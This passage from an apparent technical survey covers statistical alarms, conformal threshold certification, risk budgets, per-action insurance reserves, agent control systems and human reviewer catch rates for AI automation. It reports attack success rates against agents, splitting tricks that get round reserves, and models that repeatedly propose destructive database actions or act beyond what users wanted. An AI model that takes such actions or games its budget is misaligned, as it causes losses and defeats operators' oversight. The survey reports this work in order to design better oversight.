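This kind of alarm reacts more slowly if the error rate rises late. After a month of safe operation at 150 audits a day, the account would have shrunk so far that detecting a jump to 3% would take about 5,400 checks, or another 36 days. Restarting the account every week would prevent this, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the firm might get two or three false alarms a year. Timans and colleagues instead bet nothing while the estimated error rate is below the limit, and use only recent outcomes. A shorter window speeds up the reaction but increases the risk of false alarms.

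The alarm was tested on a photo classifier, with images of a kind it had not been trained on gradually mixed in, and on satellite pictures in which land use changed over the years. Watching only the running average led to too many false alarms. The betting account was the fastest of the methods that kept false alarms under control. As the drift grew worse, fewer thresholds remained usable, until none were left and the model needed an update.

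### Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo use betting accounts to choose the threshold as well as to test it. Their example is a regional hospital that runs its own model for answering clinical questions and updates it weekly. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and guideline citations. An early cluster of failures would breach the contract even if the quarterly average were good. The hospital also cannot pool results with other hospitals, because its data may not leave the premises.

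Conformal Selective Acting keeps a separate account for each of 15 candidate thresholds. The model drafts an answer and scores it, and the gate releases the draft if the score is within the current threshold. The automatic check then examines the draft, even if the gate withheld it, and the method adds the result to the account of every threshold that would have let the draft through. When an account reaches its required level, the method certifies that threshold. The gate always uses the most permissive certified threshold and releases nothing if none is certified.

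Testing 15 thresholds at once requires a higher bar. If the refund firm split its 5% failure probability evenly among them, the bar would rise from 20 to 300. At a stake of 0.5, certification would take about 1,140 correct decisions in a row instead of 600.

The guarantee limits the autonomous error rate. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the failure rate among the N answers released so far is, at every moment, at most

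α + an allowance for drift + a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√N

Every method needs a margin, because if the first released answer is wrong, the failure rate at that moment is 100%. In the tests, the margin was between 1.2 and 3.0 percentage points. Khosravi and Huo set δ at 10%, so the bound holds with a probability of at least 80%.

The earlier method A-RCPS also uses betting accounts but limits the overall error rate. In a simulation with a 10% limit, it held that rate to 4.2%, while 14.7% of the released answers were wrong.

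The main tests used eight sets of questions from medicine, finance, law, science and mathematics, with six limits from 5% to 30%. Conformal Selective Acting had no violations in 480 streams. With one limit per set, between 5% and 25%, it released 52.7% of answers on average. Conformal risk control also had no violations, but at those limits it released no answers on six of the eight sets.

In live tests, the researchers retrained the model after every 100 questions. In another 16 tests, they arranged the questions in difficult orders, such as easy ones before hard ones. The table includes NEX-Conf, which reweights past cases and has a guarantee that holds at each moment separately but not at all moments together.

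| Method | Live tests without a violation (of 4) | Lowest share released in a live test | Reordered tests with a violation (of 16) | Reordered tests with nothing released (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 4 | 52.0% | 0 | 9 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 2.8% | 4 | 9 |
| Learn then Test | 4 | 14.2% | 4 | 10 |
| NEX-Conf | 1 | 79.8% | 12 | 0 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 1 | 90.7% | 15 | 0 |
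| Releasing everything | 0 | 100% | 16 | 0 |

The comparison puts adaptive conformal inference at a disadvantage because the method was not designed to hold at every moment. The violation counts also exclude the first 500 releases, even though the hospital fears early clusters.

A fifth live test, on mathematics problems with a 40% limit, is another reason to be cautious about these counts. The failure rate under Conformal Selective Acting peaked at 57.7% after the first 500 releases and ended at 32.2%. Khosravi and Huo recorded no violation because, in this test, they did not count failure rates that exceeded the limit by less than the bound's margin. Adaptive conformal inference peaked lower, at 53.2%, but ended at 44.0%, and they recorded violations in all 20 runs. The final rates are better evidence for the method here than the violation counts.

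The method would not have helped the hospital in the example. Under a 5% limit, the method released no answers on any of the four medical question sets, mainly because the models made too many errors. On one set of medical exam questions, 31.5% of the answers were wrong, so even with a perfect ranking the method would have had to withhold 28% of them to meet the limit. The live tests used limits of 15% to 40%, which few hospitals would accept.

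The staking rule is also an obstacle when the limit is strict. Khosravi and Huo set each stake to the average safety margin so far, divided by (1 − α)². With a 1% limit, that margin can't exceed 1%, so the stake can't rise much above 0.01, and even an error-free gate would need about 29,000 correct decisions to reach a balance of 20. The refund firm would do better with a fixed stake of 0.5. The guarantee would still hold, because it covers any stake between 0 and 1/(1 − α) that the firm chooses before seeing the outcome.

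The guarantee also requires that the check return a verdict on every draft, that the failure rate never fall as the threshold loosens, and that drift be limited. The tested version never revokes a certificate, so a threshold that was safe once must remain safe. In the live mathematics test, however, the highest safe threshold fell three times in eight rounds.

For less stable systems, Khosravi and Huo describe a version that cancels all certificates at preset times and starts again. They suggest restarting every 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, or every 200 to 500 if the model changes often. Recertification takes about 100 to 400 rounds, so at the shorter interval the system could spend most of its time waiting for a certificate.

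### When the verdict is late or wrong

A betting account still works when verdicts arrive late, because the firm can queue decisions and update the account as their verdicts come in. Late verdicts delay certification, but they also delay any alarm, and errors continue in the meantime. If verdicts take three days, the refund firm makes 22,500 autonomous decisions before it sees any evidence about the first one.

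Delayed feedback affects long-run controllers more. In *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, Wang and Simeone (2026) give a bound that adds the longest delay, measured in decisions, to the number of extra errors allowed. At 10,000 requests a day, a two-day delay adds 20,000 errors. Over a month's 300,000 requests, that is 6.7 percentage points on top of a 1% limit, which makes the guarantee useless for a monthly contract. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) explains that the threshold can also overshoot, because the system makes many more decisions before the effect of an adjustment becomes visible.

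*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) suggests running separate copies of a controller in rotation, so that the verdict on each copy's last decision arrives before its next turn. With a two-day delay, the refund firm would need 20,000 copies, and each would handle only 15 requests a month. The method is better suited to a forecaster who makes one prediction a day. Even then, a late verdict may describe conditions that no longer exist. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) argues that the delay itself matters less than how useful the information is when it arrives.

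Some outcomes never arrive because following up every case is too expensive. A hospital, for example, can track only so many patients. Wang and Simeone pick cases to track at random and give each observed outcome more weight to make up for the missing ones. The average settles as fast as it would with full tracking, even if the number of cases tracked at once grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions per unit of delay.

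Random checks also work for betting accounts, but certification takes proportionally longer as checks become less frequent. In a test on mathematics problems, Khosravi and Huo went from checking every draft to checking one in ten. The first certificate then took 705 rounds instead of 70, and the share released fell from 92.8% to 46.7%. The final failure rate was well below the 40% limit, but violations occurred in six of 20 runs, up from one.

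If the firm checks only the decisions that the gate already automates, it can keep testing the current threshold but can never certify a looser one. To expand into band C, it needs verdicts on band C requests. It can get these from staff decisions on escalated cases if it also records what the model would have done.

Wrong verdicts are more dangerous than late ones, because every guarantee here concerns errors as the check records them. Khosravi and Huo flipped up to 20% of verdicts at random. The measured failure rate stayed below the 30% limit, but the share of answers released fell from 59.8% to 35.0%. Random flips are a mild test, because when most answers are right, flips create more false errors than they hide, and the gate becomes more cautious.

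A check that consistently misses a certain kind of error makes the measured error rate too low. If the refund firm's check missed half of all errors and flagged no correct decisions, a measured rate of 1% would mean a true rate of 2%. To keep the true rate at 1%, the firm would have to hold the measured rate to 0.5%. It could only learn how many errors the check misses by having people re-examine a random sample of the decisions that passed.

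### What an alarm should change

An alarm should lower the threshold before anyone finds the cause. If the account for bands A to C reaches its alarm level but the account for A and B does not, the firm can return band C to staff and keep A and B automated, which cuts the autonomous share from 90% to 75%. If every threshold is in alarm, the gate should escalate every decision until the firm has a better model. A firm that chooses among several thresholds this way should raise each alarm level, because the false-alarm guarantee in Timans and colleagues' method applies to each threshold separately, not to the choice among them.

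An alarm is enough to lower the share of autonomous decisions, but the firm should not restore the old threshold just because the alarm has stopped. The old certificate was based on cases from before the drift, so the firm has to restart the account at 1 and obtain a new certificate on current cases before raising the share again.

When a change is known in advance, the firm doesn't need to wait for an alarm. It can cancel the certificate on the day it installs a new model and return to the old threshold only after new checks. *Soei* (2026) proposes automatic demotion for coding agents when a metric passes its threshold, for instance after a model upgrade. Khosravi and Huo also suggest monitoring the accuracy of the predicted probabilities and treating a sustained worsening of more than 20% as a reason to restart certification early.

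Even a good alarm sounds only after some harm has occurred. If the error rate with bands A and B automated jumped to 3% on the first day of monitoring, the 230 audits needed to detect it would take about a day and a half at 150 a day. By then the firm would have made roughly 340 wrong autonomous decisions, and its audits would have found about seven of them. Doubling the daily audits would halve the delay and the number of errors. Otherwise, the firm has to limit in advance how much harm the system can do before anyone notices.

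## Budgets for risk that adds up over many decisions

A risk budget sets a limit on cumulative risk in advance, and the system has to escalate once the next decision would exceed that limit. Budgets matter most when a system makes many decisions, because risks that look negligible individually can add up to a serious one.

### How small risks accumulate

Suppose an AI agent has a 0.2% chance of an error at each step of a 50-step task, and any error makes the task fail. If the errors are independent, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.998^50, or 9.5%. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so cutting the error rate to 0.02% per step, a tenth of the original rate, keeps the chance of failure to at most 1%.

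The union bound holds even if the errors are related, but it can overstate the risk. If the same 0.2% of tasks went wrong at every step and the others never did, only 0.2% of tasks would fail. The designer can also divide the 1% budget unevenly. If 45 of the steps are searches that can do no harm, each of the other five can have an error rate of 0.2%.

Harm can also build up from steps that are each permitted. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a planted log entry and keeps restarting a service. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service down.

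For the refund firm, a 1% limit on the autonomous error rate allowed an autonomous share of 88.3%, with 88 expected errors a day. If the contract also caps expected errors at 50 a day, bands A and B use 35 of them. The other 15 cover 375 requests in band C, so the share falls to 78.75%. If volume then doubles, band A uses 20 errors and the remaining 30 cover only 3,000 of the 5,000 requests in band B, so the share drops to 65%.

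### Maximising reward under a total cost

An agent's decisions also affect one another, which refund decisions mostly do not. Reading an untrusted web page does no harm in itself, but it may contain instructions that make a later step dangerous. A Markov decision process describes such problems with a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward for each action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each action and a budget B for the total:

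maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)]  subject to  E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ B

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action, r is the reward and c is the cost. If the reward is 1 for each autonomous decision, the cost is that decision's expected harm, and no decision affects the next, this is the same as the refund firm's budget problem.

The constraint limits only the expected total, so it permits policies that risk large losses. A policy that does $500,000 of harm on one day in ten and none on the others has the same expected harm as a policy that does $50,000 every day. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $500,000 needs a stricter kind of bound.

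The refund firm's cap of 50 errors a day could mean any of the things below. The figures assume that errors are independent and that the firm learns about them only after the day ends.

| What the cap of 50 limits | Expected errors a day | Autonomous share |
|---|---|---|
| The average over all days | 50 | 78.75% |
| The count on 95% of days | About 40 | 76.2% |
| The average count on the worst 5% of days | About 37 | 75.5% |
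| The count on every possible day | 0.1 | 0.5% |

Under the cap on the average, the count would exceed 50 by chance alone on nearly half of all days. The bound for 95% of days is a high-probability bound. The bound on the worst 5% of days uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in a chosen worst fraction of cases.

The high-probability and CVaR bounds give similar shares here, but the CVaR bound is more sensitive to rare disasters. Suppose a software fault adds 1,000 errors on one day in 100. The high-probability bound hardly changes, because it excludes the worst 5% of days. The CVaR rises by about 200 errors, because the fault occurs on a fifth of those days.

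A bound on errors that must hold on every possible day severely limits the number of autonomous decisions. Any of them could be wrong, so the firm can guarantee at most 50 errors a day only by making at most 50 autonomous decisions a day. Such a bound is more practical for quantities that are known before the gate acts, such as the size of a refund. If the gate declines any refund that would take the day's autonomous payouts above $50,000, fraudulent payouts from those decisions can't exceed $50,000 on any day.

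### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

A gate whose only input is the current request must use the same risk threshold whether the whole budget remains or almost none does. The designer can fix this by adding the remaining budget to the state. Each action then reduces the balance by the risk it adds, and the policy chooses the next action based on both the case and the balance. It can lower the threshold and escalate more when earlier actions have used much of the budget, or accept requests it would otherwise have escalated when they have used little.

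The firm doesn't know an action's actual harm when it acts, so it must deduct an estimate from the budget. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) deducts a cautious upper bound on each action's risk and allows the action only if that amount fits the remaining balance. The total deducted therefore never exceeds the starting budget on any run. The true risk is certain to stay within the budget only if all the upper bounds are correct, which the method guarantees with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

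Using CVaR at each step may also lead a policy to reverse its earlier choices as the task proceeds, because one plan can have a lower CVaR than another in every situation that might arise tomorrow, yet a higher CVaR today. Chen avoids this by building the risk measure backwards from the last step, so that today's ranking of plans agrees with tomorrow's.

### Pricing each action against a safe default

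Insurers set money aside for each policy they write, in case of a claim. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) applies the same idea to each action of an AI agent that has an outside effect, such as a payment or a database change. A contract fixes a safe default for each kind of action. For example, the agent logs a proposed table deletion instead of carrying it out, and drafts a large refund for a person to approve. The amount set aside for an action is the extra risk of carrying it out rather than its default, plus a margin for estimation error. Nothing is set aside for reading data, adding records or making payments below a fixed cap.

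If the risk assigned to an action fits within the remaining budget, the gate reserves that amount and issues a permit for that one action. The permit lapses if the relevant data change before the agent uses it. If the risk exceeds the remaining budget, the agent carries out the safe default or a person decides. The gate does not return the reserved amount when an action turns out well.

Chen's guarantee for a whole task uses the union bound, so for 95% confidence across 50 actions, each action's reserve must cover its loss with 99.9% probability. Setting reserves this cautiously uses up the budget sooner than the actual losses would.

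The Authority Frontier is Chen's term for the share of authority that the gate releases at each budget. Authority means the agent's proposed actions with outside effects, weighted in most of the tests by type and amount. The table gives the budget needed to release half, three quarters and nine tenths of the authority in four environments. The retail and airline figures come from replaying published records of an agent's work.

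| Environment | 50% released | 75% released | 90% released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund simulation | 289 | 651 | 867 |
| Retail records | 576 | 876 | 1,079 |
| Airline records | 1,014 | 2,150 | Not reached |
| Database | 6,457 | Not reached | Not reached |

The budget needed to release half the authority varies 22-fold across environments and is highest where the worst actions are hardest to undo. One passage in the paper puts the database figure above 8,000, but it also reports that 55% is released at 8,000, which fits a figure below 8,000. Most of the spread comes from the overall scale of the prices. Dividing each figure by the average budget needed to release everything in that environment reduces the spread to less than threefold.

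In the refund simulation, pricing reduced losses much more than a simple rule did. A fixed cap on each action released 75% of the authority with an average loss of $287, hardly better than the $302 with no gate. A budget of 700 released 77% with an average loss of $147. The simulation had only five scenarios, but it penalized wrongly refusing a customer, so the gate could not score well by blocking everything.

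In the database, a slightly larger budget made the agent much more dangerous. With a budget of 6,250, no run included a destructive action and the average loss was $227. When the budget was 6,500, 53% of runs included one and the average loss rose to $947. A firm that sets a budget should therefore check which type of action the last few units allow.

Chen also ran a small live test in which three language models worked on two database tasks, five times each. With a budget of 500, the gate prevented all the losses seen without it. This was to be expected, because the harmful actions would have used far more than 500. After their first refusal, the models made further proposals that would draw on the budget. On a task that invited them to delete a table, GPT-5.4-mini made an average of 2.0 such proposals, DeepSeek-V3.1 made 1.4 and GPT-4.1-mini made 1.0. On a task that involved deleting old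 rows, the order reversed: GPT-4.1-mini made 2.4, DeepSeek-V3.1 made 2.0 and GPT-5.4-mini made 1.2.

Five runs are too few to rank the models, but persistence matters when setting a budget. Each new proposal is another chance for the gate to underestimate the risk of a harmful action, and may also take up a reviewer's time. When the budget rose to 6,500, both GPT models deleted the table in all five runs, while DeepSeek did so in two.

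### Budgeting for the worst outcomes of a step

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) focuses on multi-step attacks. Its system stores the accumulated cost in the state. Before the agent acts, the system samples 200 possible outcomes of the proposed action and assigns each a cost. It then averages roughly the worst 5%, giving more weight to the worst of them, and compares this weighted average with the remaining budget.

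Each action's risk score combines fixed rules with a language model's judgement. The rules check for personal data, outside recipients and words like "delete" or "payment", among other signs. Under the rules alone, a low-risk read can score as little as 0.4, while an irreversible action in the most dangerous category scores at least 26.4. The whole budget is 20, so such an action would exceed it even at the start.

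If the worst-case average exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the action, returns to the previous state and tries a different action. After a set number of failed retries, such as three, it gives a safe stock response and ends the task. If the average equals the remaining budget, the agent may act but must then stop.

Pan and colleagues tested the system with four language models. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

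| Attack | No defence | With the tail-risk budget |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 76.9% | 45.2% |
| Malicious instructions in material the agent reads | 48.6% | 29.7% |
| Backdoor triggered during the task | 85.2% | 35.2% |

When not under attack, the agents completed 63.6% of tasks with the defence and 61.8% without it. The defence did not reduce useful work on this benchmark, but an agent that fails against 30% to 45% of attacks is still far from safe. The defence also took 2.3 times as much computation.

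Without either the shared budget or the focus on bad outcomes, the defence did no better than no defence at all. Attacks through the user's request succeeded 79% of the time when Pan and colleagues replaced the worst-case average with an ordinary one, and 86% of the time when they removed the shared budget.

The autonomous share may fall more than the task results suggest. On another benchmark, with GPT-4o, the system missed 3.9% of risky cases but flagged 36.7% of harmless ones. At that rate, if the refund firm escalated every flagged case, its staff would have to review more than a third of its harmless requests.

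### Running totals of ordinary behaviour

RATION, a control system for agents by Du and colleagues, tracks three counts instead of estimating harm: tool calls, calls that change something or contact an outside party, and tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). It compares each count with the 95th percentile from past harmless runs of similar tasks. It also extracts explicit limits from the user's request, such as an approved recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or no more than three emails.

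The system always blocks an action that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool outside the allowed list. If an action would take a count above its usual range, the system only pauses it while the agent reconsiders whether the task needs it. The system then raises the limit on that count by half, so the agent can continue if it still judges the action necessary. After three pauses, the limit is more than three times its original value. These soft limits therefore make the agent reconsider but do not cap the total.

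On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5%. The agent completed 69.1% of its tasks under attack, up from 65.7%. When there was no attack, it completed about 80% with or without RATION. On the other three benchmarks, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Du and colleagues also tested turning on the controls one at a time on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks.

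| Controls in use | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Explicit limits on single actions | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Explicit limits on totals added | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| List of allowed tools added | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Soft limits on running counts added | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the explicit limits, which apply only when the user states them. The soft limits stopped most of the remaining attacks but also reduced the number of tasks completed.

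In the telecom part of DTap, attackers who knew how RATION worked raised their success rate from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. Their successful automated attacks altered the agent's tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each run cut the rate to 1.2%.

### When the prices are wrong

None of these budgets directly enforces a clause such as "expected losses may not exceed $40,000 a month". Chen's prices depend on an assumed model of losses, Pan and colleagues use a points scale, and RATION counts activity. To enforce it, the firm needs dollar prices that match what its errors actually cost.

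Even if risk estimates are right on average, the gate can exceed its error budget because it selects actions whose estimated risk is low. Suppose 1,000 requests each have a 4% chance of error, but a noisy score rates half of them at 2% and half at 6%. A gate with room for ten more errors would automate the 500 rated at 2% and get 20 errors on average. Adding a safety margin to each estimate reduces this problem but also lowers the autonomous share.

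Audits can show that a firm's risk estimates are too low. If the firm budgets for 50 errors a day across 7,875 autonomous decisions, 4,500 audits in a month should find about 29 errors. If they found 45, the firm would have good reason to raise its estimates.

The gate can also set too low a reserve for a harmful action because of the action's form. In one of Chen's tests, a command to delete a table called for a reserve of 1,000. When the agent sent the same command through a general-purpose database tool, the gate treated it as an ordinary outside message, reserved only 230 and let it run on a budget of 500. Chen's remedy is to use fixed rules, with no language model, to translate the contents of such messages into a known type of action before setting the reserve.

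Requests that the gate cannot read cause the opposite mistake, making an unreliable model look safe. A follow-up paper, *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), reports that about 36% of one model's requests were invalid. If the gate records these requests as harmless, the operator may save money by using a model that fails often. Chen proposes charging a fee for each failed request and sending the request to a person.

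### Errors with a common cause

A budget based on estimated risk can fail when the firm most needs it. If the error rate with bands A and B automated jumped from 0.47% to 3%, the firm would make 225 errors a day, but the gate would still deduct only 35 from the budget because its risk estimates had not changed. A cap on something the gate can measure directly, such as the number of autonomous decisions or the dollars paid out, would still hold.

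In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after installing software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. At that average rate, losses would have reached a $20 million cap in about two minutes. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, estimate that faster shutdowns and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the expected loss by 83%. That figure depends on an assumed 15% chance that a fault would cause harm even with these controls, so it is more useful as an illustration of their method than as a measure of what oversight would have saved.

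Spreading risk over many customers does not help when one fault affects them all. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) therefore includes sublimits and reinsurance in its design of insurance for AI agents. A sublimit is a smaller cap, within the total limit, on one kind of loss. The refund firm could allow at most ten expected errors a day from any one product or merchant, and give a new version of its model its own small budget. These sublimits work only if the firm has guessed which causes its errors might share.

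### Split actions and budgets that reset

An agent or a customer can sometimes avoid a reserve requirement by splitting an action into smaller ones. In Chen's refund test, a $500 refund needed a reserve of 675, which exceeded the budget of 500. Ten $50 coupons were each below the cap under which payments need no reserve, so the gate approved the same $500 in total without reserving anything.

The remedy is to price each payment by how much it raises the total. If E is the total paid so far to one customer by one merchant within a set period, the required reserve is

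1.5 × (E − 50), or zero if E is below 50

The first $50 coupon then requires no reserve, and each of the next nine requires a reserve of 75, for a total of 675, the same as for the single refund. The order and size of the individual payments make no difference, because the total reserve depends only on the final value of E.

This still lets part of the split refund through, because with a budget of 500 the gate would approve seven coupons, worth $350, before exhausting it. Chen therefore calculates the charge for the whole bundle before approving any of it. That works if the agent submits the coupons together, but if they arrive over several days, the gate may approve most of them before it detects that they form a bundle.

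Budgets that restart create a similar loophole. If the firm's daily budget resets at midnight, a fault could use up one budget just before midnight and another just after. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this. Likewise, an agent with a budget for each session could get 20 budgets by opening 20 sessions.

Chen's follow-up closes this gap by adding up the exposure of all sessions, accounts and agents under common control and charging for the total. Splitting exposure among them then doesn't reduce the charge, but the proof assumes that the contract can identify who controls each account. That assumption would not hold for a fraud ring with 50 apparently unrelated customers.

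Risk budgets also need to cover delegated work. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an agent that delegates work to another can pass on only a narrower budget, not a fresh one.

### Spending the budget too early

A gate that approves every action within the remaining risk budget may use up that budget on trivial work. Suppose the budget has room for one more risky request, and ten such requests are still to come. Each has a 10% chance of saving staff ten minutes and otherwise saves one minute. Automating the first request saves 1.9 minutes on average. Waiting for a ten-minute request, and accepting a one-minute request only if it is the last, saves 6.9 minutes on average.

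A policy whose state includes the remaining budget can learn to wait in this way if its reward reflects the time saved. If the reward is only the autonomous share, every request counts the same, so the reward doesn't favor saving the budget for valuable ones. A simpler remedy is to reserve part of the budget for high-value cases.

An agent can also use up its budget without producing anything. Tripathi and colleagues address this for budgets of money and computation. When an agent has spent a substantial amount and saved no result, their system restricts it to actions that produce something usable, such as a draft or a partial record. In their evaluation, no run exhausted its budget without producing a result. An equivalent rule for a risk budget would reserve enough to finish or safely undo a task the agent has begun, since stopping halfway through a database change can be worse than completing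 it or never starting.

Running out of budget early can also overload the staff. If the refund firm's budget ran out at 3 p.m., the 3,000 requests that arrived afterward would all go to a staff that normally handles about 2,100 a day. Releasing the budget in hourly portions would spread out the escalations and limit how much of it an attacker could use up at once by flooding the gate with risky requests.

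## How much human reviewers can catch

Error limits and risk budgets both work by sending cases to people, so they protect customers only if people decide those cases correctly. The earlier calculations used a 2% error rate for the refund firm's staff, however many requests they handled. Suppose instead that the rate is 2% when they handle 1,167 requests a day but rises to 8% at 2,500, because they have less time for each one.

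| Autonomous share | Requests to staff a day | Staff error rate | Errors a day, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.3% | 1,167 | 2% | 112 |
| 75% | 2,500 | 8% | 235 |
| 75%, if staff stayed at 2% | 2,500 | 2% | 85 |

Customers get more than twice as many wrong answers at the 75% share, even though the autonomous error rate falls from 1% to 0.47%. Lowering the share moves 1,333 band C requests to staff, who get about 107 of them wrong, while the model would have got 53 wrong. The extra work also makes staff less accurate on the 1,167 requests they already had, which adds another 70 errors. A learning-to-defer rule that treats reviewers' accuracy as fixed would leave out those 70 errors. The 75% share gives customers fewer wrong answers only if staff can handle 2,500 requests a day with an error rate below about 3.1%.

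People who supervise AI agents often approve or refuse an action the agent proposes, rather than deciding the case from scratch. The key quantity is then their catch rate, the share of wrong proposals they stop. If the refund firm's staff reviewed all 10,000 proposals a day this way, they would have to catch at least 59% of the 245 wrong ones to cut the end-to-end error rate to 1%.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a general formula. The share of outputs that people must review is at least

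(target accuracy − system's accuracy) / (system's error rate × catch rate)

If a system is right 55% of the time, the target is 80% and reviewers catch 65% of errors, they must review at least 85% of outputs. If the calculated minimum is above 100%, the reviewers cannot reach the target even by reviewing every output. The formula assumes that the reviewed outputs contain errors at the average rate, so a firm with a risk score that reliably picks out likely errors can review fewer.

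### People compared with an automated check

Anthropic measured catch rates for Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code used to ask users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that allows or blocks each action) makes most of these decisions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the company's decision in August 2026 to make auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers.

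Users approved 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove they were careless, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. But by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published counts imply this breakdown:

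| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If the refund firm's staff caught wrong proposals at the testers' rate, escalating bands C and D would remove 29 of the 210 errors in those bands.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, not from following the same people as they tired. The testers who reached 50 prompts may just have been the ones who clicked fastest.

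Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate of harm was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

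One reason for caution is that Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also worked outside their own projects, where they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed, and people may check commands more carefully when their own work is at risk. The test was narrow, with only one blatant command per tester, and Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier wrongly stopped during the test.

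Anthropic did not randomise the production sessions either. Users chose the mode themselves, perhaps based on the task's risk. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems tended to flag auto mode sessions because of commands that the classifier had already blocked, the share of those sessions with real harm would look low.

An earlier version of the classifier did less well on real mistakes, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production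 systems.

Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available to ask, the program stops. People therefore take over when the agent has repeatedly proposed commands that the classifier rates as dangerous. They may do better than the testers, because they will have answered few prompts by then and the repeated blocks serve as a warning. The controlled study did not cover this situation.

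### Why reviewers miss errors

People caught more in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who approved or denied every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. For another group, a model screened the actions first and referred ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task. This group still blocked only 54% of the seven.

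The higher catch rates are probably partly due to the study's design, since more than a third of the actions were out of bounds and nobody had to answer more than 18 prompts. Some of the out-of-bounds actions were mild, though. More than 80% of people in both groups let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have welcomed the call. Excluding that action, people approved 32% of the out-of-bounds actions when they saw every action and 40% when the model screened first.

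Scrutiny may also fall over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 people who reviewed such code repeatedly. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of reviews and the last. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects declined, which suggests that reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, which would make more approvals and fewer comments reasonable, and the study had no direct measure of the code's quality.

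Even active reviewers can miss a defect. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but they didn't run the checks that would have revealed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the results. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A firm therefore can't count on reviewers to notice when they need to look harder.

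### Queues and the price of a reviewer's time

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model reviewers as a queue. Cases arrive at random, each with a risk score, and the gate either automates a case or adds it to the queue. The automated system also switches at random between a normal state and states of drift, in which the same score means a costlier error. The best policy is to escalate a case when

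expected cost of automating it ≥ cost of a review + V(q + 1) − V(q)

Here q is the number of cases waiting or under review, and V(q) is the expected future cost with a queue of that length. The difference V(q + 1) − V(q) is the shadow price of reviewer capacity, the cost of delaying the other cases by adding one more.

As the queue grows, the shadow price rises and the threshold moves, so the gate automates cases that it would have escalated when the queue was shorter. Drift increases the expected loss from automation, which favours escalation, but it also means that many more escalations are coming, which makes reviewers' time more valuable. Wang and Rachev prove that the gate should escalate more during drift if the added loss from errors outweighs the added congestion.

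An error limit restricts how far the threshold can rise, so it sets a minimum number of escalations. If the long-run average of that minimum exceeds what staff can handle, no policy can both meet the error limit and keep the queue finite.

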